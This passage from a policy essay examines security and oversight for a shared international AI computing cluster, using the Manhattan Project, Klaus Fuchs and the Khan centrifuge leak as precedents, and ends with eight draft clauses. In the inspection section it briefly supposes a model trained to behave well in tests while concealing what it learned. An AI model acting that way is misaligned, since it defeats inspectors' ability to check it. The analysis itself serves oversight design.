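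The companies have since adopted some of RAND's measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, a list of the only software that may run on staff computers, and limits on outgoing data. But shortly before, it had narrowed the standard to exclude insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, who are the employees who could do the most damage. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels, recommending roughly level 2 for models that could greatly help hackers and level 3 or 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. These are targets, so outsiders can't tell from them what Google has in place.

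OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to its research weights and that it controlled outgoing traffic. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to block internet connections by default and to keep some technology on offline computers. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues the company had admitted to the project. All of this comes from the companies or from unnamed staff, and former OpenAI employees have described serious lapses to Reuters. The published measures also protect weights much better than ideas, and only OpenAI's rule about conversations resembles Urenco's need-to-know rule.

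### Fifty people instead of 500

If a fifth of the people who know a secret leave each year, and one in a hundred of those who leave passes it on, cutting the number who know it from 500 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Over five years, the smaller group's chance of a leak is still 39 percent, so limiting access protects a training method, which is soon out of date, much better than it protects a centrifuge design.

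If the cluster instead keeps all 500 people but gives each group of 50 a tenth of the secret, a hundred people still leave every year, and the chance that somebody talks is still 63 percent. But each leak gives away only one part, and any particular part has a 10 percent chance of getting out. If 20 people must see all ten parts to combine them, four of them leave each year, and the chance that the whole secret leaks through them is about 4 percent.

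These figures apply only if staff don't share information across compartments. But people on different teams can talk over lunch, and former colleagues can compare notes at a new employer. A rival that hires one person from each of the ten groups can assemble the whole secret without a break-in.

### What compartments cost

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the classic example of both the drawbacks and the benefits of compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments. J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow scientists at Los Alamos to discuss the whole problem among themselves, and the laboratory solved it in little over two years. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy, and the open discussion helped him pass a great deal to the Soviet Union.

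The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what they were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman was speaking thirty years later and may have embellished the story, and the group had also found a better way to run the machines. But the technicians worked out that method themselves after they learned the purpose, and it is hard for people to improve a calculation when they don't know what it is for.

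Compartments can also be dangerous. According to Feynman, staff at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with much less material than a bomb needs. They stored large quantities of it until Los Alamos sent people to explain the danger. An AI facility could make a similar mistake if the team that discovered a model's dangerous ability could not tell the team about to connect the model to the internet.

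Compartmentalization can also lead to duplicated work. The Urenco states limited duplication by putting all centrifuge development in one company, ETC. Under the Cardiff treaty, the governments may not start a commercial centrifuge project elsewhere unless ETC has turned it down. Much of what a laboratory knows is which experiments have failed, so an AI cluster that split its researchers into closed teams would end up repeating some of those failures. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing power this would waste. Good compartments also evidently take some time to work out. One OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that under the early rules for o1 "you either had everything or nothing", and that the company later gave people access to the parts they needed.

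American agencies have alternated between sharing more and sharing less. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that need-to-know habits had kept intelligence agencies from combining what they knew, and urged them to share more. The State Department then put many of its diplomatic cables on a shared government network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them, from embassies all over the world. After the leak, the department cut the network's access to the cables. The operators of a shared AI cluster could avoid some of these problems by sharing safety warnings widely and training methods narrowly, though the two overlap when the method itself makes a model dangerous.

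### Secrecy against oversight

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, few of whom knew they were making a bomb. So compartments can hide a project's purpose from the people who work on it, which should worry the members of a shared cluster. If its managers wanted to train a model for their own ends, or secretly give one member more than its share, each team would see only a harmless part of the work.

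Outsiders also struggle to check whether need-to-know rules work. In 2006 Dutch MPs from the Socialist Party argued that the Khan case had exposed a basic weakness in need-to-know. The government replied that the old rules would have been enough if people had followed them, and that it had since tightened the checks. It could not describe the new measures because they were secret. When GreenLeft MPs asked whether parliament would see the security agencies' advice to the joint committee, the government said that was secret too. Its reply may have been true, but MPs could not check it, and in 1980 the government had given parliament a report that left out the most advanced centrifuge.

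The usual remedy is to let a few people see into all the compartments. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes this for a project under the US government. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list. They would report to a board with binding authority, to internal auditors, and to a risk team separate from the people managing the risks. She points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her board would answer to one government, though, and the other members of a shared cluster would want seats on it.

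Inspectors increase the number of people who know the secrets. Suppose each of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan sends two inspectors who may see everything. With 50 staff and 18 inspectors, the yearly chance of a leak rises from about 10 to 13 percent, if inspectors leave and talk at the same rates as staff. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for knowing what the managers are doing. But a government inspector's job is to report home, and a government that learns a valuable training method may well use it. Realistically, the members can either accept that the method will spread among them or restrict what inspectors see.

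Nuclear inspectors solved a version of this problem. According to Rosenthal's note, six countries, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom held talks between 1980 and 1983 and agreed on how to inspect centrifuge plants. Inspectors measure the uranium and make some visits to the cascade halls at short notice. This lets them establish, without learning how the machines work, that a plant is not making weapons-grade material. Inspectors at an AI cluster could similarly check how much computing power each project uses and test the finished models through the interface. This would expose an undeclared training run. It would be much less reliable against a model that managers had trained to behave well in tests, because the model might conceal what it had learned, whereas an instrument can measure how enriched uranium is.

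### Fewer people, more software

AI systems now write most of the code at leading labs, so perhaps fewer people need to see it. The NSA had a similar hope after Edward Snowden's leaks. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent and automate their work. If a cluster needed only ten people to direct its AI agents, two would leave in a typical year, and the chance of a leak would be about 2 percent.

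But those ten people would know nearly everything, and rivals would offer them a great deal for it. If that raised the chance that a departing employee talks from 1 to 5 percent, the yearly risk would return to about 10 percent, and each leak would be worth far more. Epoch's test also suggests that laboratories can't limit access to so few people yet, because they still need experienced researchers to make a new method work.

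A coding agent also crosses compartments, much as Khan did when he translated. It often has to read one team's code to change another's, so an employee who questions it may learn what is in files they can't open. The operator can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the permissions of the person asking and by logging each question. In one way the agent is easier to control than a translator, because the operator can delete its working notes after each task. That advantage disappears if the operator trains its next model on the cluster's code, since the new model might repeat the code to anyone who asks.

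## Secondment, departure and reporting rules

Member governments, universities and companies would second many of the staff at a shared AI cluster. Secondment weakens a consortium's security because one member checks a person and vouches for them, and the others admit that person without seeing the evidence.

A careless member can therefore add risk out of proportion to its size. As an invented example, suppose nine members each second ten people. Eight vet well enough that one secondee in 1,000 is disloyal, but at the ninth the rate is one in 50. The chance that the cluster admits at least one disloyal secondee is then about 25 percent, compared with 9 percent if all nine were careful. The ninth member sends 11 percent of the people and accounts for about 70 percent of the risk. In practice, the other eight would have trouble finding out which member was careless.

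### Klaus Fuchs and the British assurance

The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project on a loan of this kind. He had fled Germany for Britain in 1933. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog, he had clearance for the British atomic project from 1941. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, write that MI5, the British security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but that Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him.

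In late 1943 Fuchs went to New York with the British mission to the Manhattan Project. US congressional staff explained in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that the project had written British assurances about him and made no inquiries of its own, "because the United Kingdom is a sovereign nation". They also found that the British had known in 1941 of Gestapo reports that called Fuchs a Communist, but could not check them. The Americans therefore relied on Britain, which had relied partly on the word of a colleague who needed a physicist. Fuchs worked on the bomb at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. In 1950 a London court sentenced him to 14 years.

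American officials went on accepting their allies' assurances after the war. According to an FBI summary of the case, in October 1947 a British official asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, to clear Fuchs for another visit. The commission agreed within 16 days and apparently never asked the FBI to check his name, although the FBI was by then responsible for investigating people who would see atomic secrets. In 1949 the bureau found his name in a spy suspect's notebook that Canadian police had seized in 1946, so a check in 1947 might have turned it up. The FBI had an interest in blaming others, but the commission itself said it accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours".

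The congressional staff listed four people as having betrayed atomic secrets, and three of them were scientists who had come in on British assurances. The list overstates the problem with those assurances, because one of the three, Bruno Pontecorvo, may not have spied at all, and historians have since identified several more American spies, such as Theodore Hall at Los Alamos. But Britain had only about two dozen people among the several thousand staff at Los Alamos, and one of them did more damage than any other spy.

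Britain at least gave the Americans a written assurance about Fuchs, whereas a subcontractor supplied Khan to Almelo and nobody told the Germans, whose design he translated, that he was there. The two cases also need different remedies, since Fuchs was a citizen of a member state. To catch him, the Americans would have had to see the doubts behind the British clearance. Even then they might have accepted him, because he had a reputation for obeying security rules scrupulously and they were in a hurry. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, American scientists were almost unanimous that they could not have finished the bomb in time without the British and Canadians.

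### Who employs a secondee

A secondee has two bosses, and each can leave discipline to the other. By the British account, a government department in London paid Fuchs's salary for most of his time in America. The US War Department ran security at the Manhattan Project. In April 1943 it had agreed with the FBI, whose investigators were best placed to check Fuchs, that the bureau would not investigate anyone there unless military intelligence asked.

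ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has clearer rules. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under their 2006 agreement, the staff consists of direct employees and people seconded by the members. The director-general appoints and manages both groups. Neither group may take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. Direct employees can take disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, since international organisations are largely immune from national courts. The host can normally end a secondee's posting, but only the home employer can dismiss the person. The European Commission has a similar arrangement for seconded national experts, who stay on their governments' payrolls but must act solely in the Commission's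 interest.

ITER can accept this division because most fusion research is public. A careless engineer sent home from an AI cluster would take whatever they knew with them, and their employer might see no reason to punish them. The cluster would be safer if it directly employed everyone with access to the weights or the training methods, at least for the length of their posting. A single employer would then set the rules, pay for the notice period and have the power to dismiss people. The members would lose some control over their own experts, and companies might lend fewer of their best engineers.

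Member states can also leave. Under Tractatenblad's *Interim-Overeenkomst* (1970), the Urenco governments' stopgap agreement, each government had to keep protecting what it had received even after the agreement expired. Once a state's secondees have gone home, its former partners can rely only on a promise of this kind. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, and about 500 people from Russian institutes lost their access. CERN publishes its results, so what they remembered posed little risk, but the former partners in an AI cluster would have much more to lose.

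### Knowledge that members want to take home

Members lend people partly to learn from the project. In the summer of 1944 the physicist James Chadwick, who headed the British mission, wanted to keep Fuchs available in case Britain built its own enrichment plant. According to a letter by Chadwick, with a modern commentary by Cathcart, he asked a colleague to make sure Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, told General Groves that Fuchs would not be especially useful there. The colleague was to arrange this "by suggestion rather than direct action". Fuchs went to Los Alamos anyway. After the war he ran theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and what he and others in the mission had learned in America helped Britain test its own bomb in 1952.

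Fuchs thus passed his knowledge to Britain lawfully and to the Soviet Union by espionage. The Americans came to object even to the lawful sharing, and Congress cut off most atomic cooperation in 1946. Abecassis and colleagues want lawful sharing within their partnership of mid-sized states, whose members would regularly exchange research findings and jointly developed industrial secrets. The members would presumably want to keep those secrets from everyone else.

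The two flows are hard to tell apart because in both a person goes home and explains what worked. The members could separate them by sending knowledge home only through a joint office, which would release written reports to named people in each country. A secondee who briefed a home ministry privately would then be breaking a rule, whatever the motive. This works for knowledge that can be written down but poorly for know-how, which spreads only when people move. The members might have to accept that returning staff will teach their colleagues, and agree beforehand on which laboratories they may return to.

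Sharing also makes outside leaks more likely. If 50 people at the cluster know a secret and nine members each pass it to 20 people at home, 230 people know it. At the turnover and disclosure rates assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak rises from about 10 to 37 percent. Members who want to use the knowledge at home and still keep it secret would have to tell very few people there.

### Secondees as witnesses

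Secondees can also protect the members from each other. The kill switches and split weights in Forethought's plan are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project after building AGI. But a leader in The Hague or Tokyo can use a kill switch sensibly only if someone on site can tell them what is happening. An engineer from a partner country who works on the training runs is much more likely than a visiting inspector to notice an undeclared run.

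This conflicts with the rule that staff take no instructions from governments. Mixing the two roles caused trouble for UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and paid them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a body that employed its own inspectors. In a cluster, it would be better for each member to appoint a few declared observers to report home on how the managers use the facility. Ordinary secondees would take their concerns to the joint board and would have no duty to a government.

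A witness can also be under pressure to keep quiet. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. In a 1985 essay he recalled that American security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He could show that some of it was invented. He was allowed to leave but had to promise not to tell his colleagues why.

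### Leaving

Pontecorvo's case shows that a state may be able to do little about a departure. He had worked on reactors in Canada during the war and then at Harwell. In September 1950 he travelled through Sweden and Finland with his wife and three children and disappeared into the Soviet Union. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that it made no difference whether he had spied before, because the Soviet Union now had access to everything he knew.

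Khan also left on ordinary leave from his job. Lamont told the Commons that nobody had notified the Joint Committee of his departure, as Hansard records. FDO went on helping him. The lawyer who had defended the company later told the Ministerie van BZK that prosecutors had investigated it for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while it believed he was there on holiday. A rule requiring every contractor to be told who had left, and that those people were no longer entitled to anything, would have taken little effort.

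Paid notice is the most practical restriction on people who leave lawfully. If a cluster of 500 people loses a fifth of them each year and pays each leaver to stay at home for six months on a $500,000 annual salary, it spends $25 million a year. That is under 1 percent of the roughly $3 billion that hardware for a leading cluster cost in 2025. Non-compete law, which differs widely among the likely member states, determines how much further an employer can go. The cluster has no employment contract to enforce with seconded staff. It would need their home employer, which may itself be a rival, to promise not to assign returning staff to competing work.

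China has restricted the movements of AI staff more than any democracy is likely to. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A year later, according to the Financial Times, China barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot tell how many people such limits cover.

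Free societies restrict people who know state secrets, though usually narrowly. Since 2022 Taiwan has required people who work on core technologies with government money to get permission before visiting mainland China, and the rule applies until three years after they leave the job. American law bars former staff in certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments on security matters for 30 months. American courts have also been fairly supportive of such restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had broken a contract to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

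Europe's human rights court has been more sceptical about travel bans. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) it ruled for a man who had worked at a Soviet rocket design bureau and could not get a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. The judges pointed out that he could have passed on secrets without going abroad. An AI researcher could do so even more easily, by explaining a training method in a video call. Travel mattered more for Khan, who had to be in Pakistan to run an enrichment programme. A ban on his travel in 1975 might have set Pakistan back, but officials did not then have the evidence to justify one.

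### Telling the partners

The Treaty of Almelo required governments to report suspected leaks "without delay", but the Dutch took more than three years to do so. A clear deadline would be harder to ignore. The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive requires important companies to send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An early warning can be short and uncertain, so officials have less reason to wait until they are sure.

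A warning is not much use if the partners can't follow it up, so partners in a cluster should settle beforehand how quickly they may question a suspect in another member's custody. Britain arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950 and told the FBI a day in advance. An FBI agent flew to London at once, but British officials would not let him question Fuchs or see a copy of the confession before the trial, because publicity or disclosure could have wrecked the prosecution. After the verdict they raised further objections, including the time allowed for an appeal and questions in Parliament. Their legal reasons were sound before the trial but weaker afterwards, when, according to the FBI, some British officials also feared further embarrassment. FBI agents finally interviewed Fuchs on 20 May, fifteen weeks after his arrest. Harry Gold, the American courier who had carried his reports to Soviet officials,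 was at large throughout.

Outsiders should also check each government's reports. Under the regular reporting that the Joint Committee asked for in 1979, each national authority would describe its own performance. Hansard records that in December of that year Dalyell wanted the British government to take part in the monitoring.

### Protecting people who raise alarms

Frits Veerman waited until 2020 for official recognition as a whistleblower and died the following February. That December, lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry advised that he had no legal claim to compensation from the government.

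The law now protects whistleblowers better than it did in Veerman's time, but a cluster's staff could still fall outside it. Under the European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, an employer who punishes someone after a protected report has to prove that the report was not the reason. FDO would have struggled to prove that in Veerman's case. However, the directive leaves national rules on classified information untouched, so if member states classified the cluster's methods, many of its staff could lose this protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain staff at AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. It would not help an engineer working for an international organisation in Paris.

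OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 illustrates why staff need to know beforehand whom they may talk to. The company said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluation organisation METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

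Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can raise a real concern and break a confidentiality rule in doing so. At a shared cluster, the same dispute would have governments on either side, and the outcome would depend on which member's officials made the final decision. A written list of outside recipients, each with clearance for the subject, would at least prevent the employer from deciding whether a conversation was allowed.

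### Eight draft clauses

The clauses below turn these remedies into rules for a shared cluster. Each addresses a failure in the Khan case but has a serious drawback.

1. *Everyone who can see the cluster's secrets, including the staff of subcontractors, follows the same security rules, and every member can consult a register of their names.* Khan worked for FDO, so Urenco's other partners had no reason to know he existed. A register would have told them, but it would also be an ideal shopping list for a foreign intelligence service, and large suppliers might refuse to list hundreds of engineers.

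2. *An outside national needs the consent of all members before starting work, and again before any posting that gives wider access.* The Dutch asked nobody, either in 1972 or when Khan went to Almelo in 1974. A government could abuse this veto to block a rival's candidate or a dissident. If silence for ten working days counted as consent, hiring would be faster, but busy officials would probably let almost everyone through.

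3. *A member that vouches for someone gives the others a summary of the checks it made and of any doubts, and the host may make its own.* Britain and West Germany could not know that the check on Khan had been a search of the files. The FBI suggested something similar in March 1950, after Fuchs's arrest. Intelligence services protect their sources, however, so a summary might leave out the very doubt that mattered.

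4. *Secondees and contractors take no secret material home, and members receive the cluster's results only through a joint office.* FDO let Khan take reports home for his wife to translate. The office would be slow, and it could not pass on know-how. Members who felt short-changed would quietly ask their returning staff for the rest.

5. *A member warns all the others within 72 hours of suspecting a leak or of removing anyone from the work on security grounds, and lets them question the suspect as soon as its criminal law allows.* This would have obliged the Dutch to report in 1975, when they took Khan off the project. But notices on thin evidence would harm innocent people. Kassimeris and Price describe how MI5 had two prime suspects in 1949 and tapped the telephones of both, Fuchs and Peierls, and Peierls had done nothing wrong. Officials might also avoid formally removing a suspect so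 that the deadline never started.

6. *The cluster tells all members and contractors when anyone leaves or takes long leave, closes the person's access that day, and pays for six months away from rival work.* Khan's departure went unreported, and he kept writing to former colleagues for information. Six months' salary will not hold someone with a much larger offer, and no court would be able to enforce the clause against a person who had already reached a hostile state.

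7. *Anyone who works on the project may report a concern to an ombudsman whom the members appoint jointly, and for two years afterwards the employer needs the ombudsman's consent to dismiss them.* Veerman could turn only to his employer's managers or to a Dutch service that lost track of what he had told it. A poor employee could use a report to keep a job, and a spy could use one to find out what investigators knew. The host state would also have to let people with its secrets speak to an official it did not control.

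8. *A joint team inspects security at every site, and a member that conceals a leak may not second anyone until the others agree.* Each Urenco state judged its own compliance, and the Netherlands kept its place in the project after four years of silence. The penalty applies to concealment alone, because a state that faced suspension for the leak itself would have a strong reason to hide it. The clause would be hardest to apply to the most powerful member. In Forethought's plan the United States would host half the data centres, and a project that suspended American staff might have to stop work.
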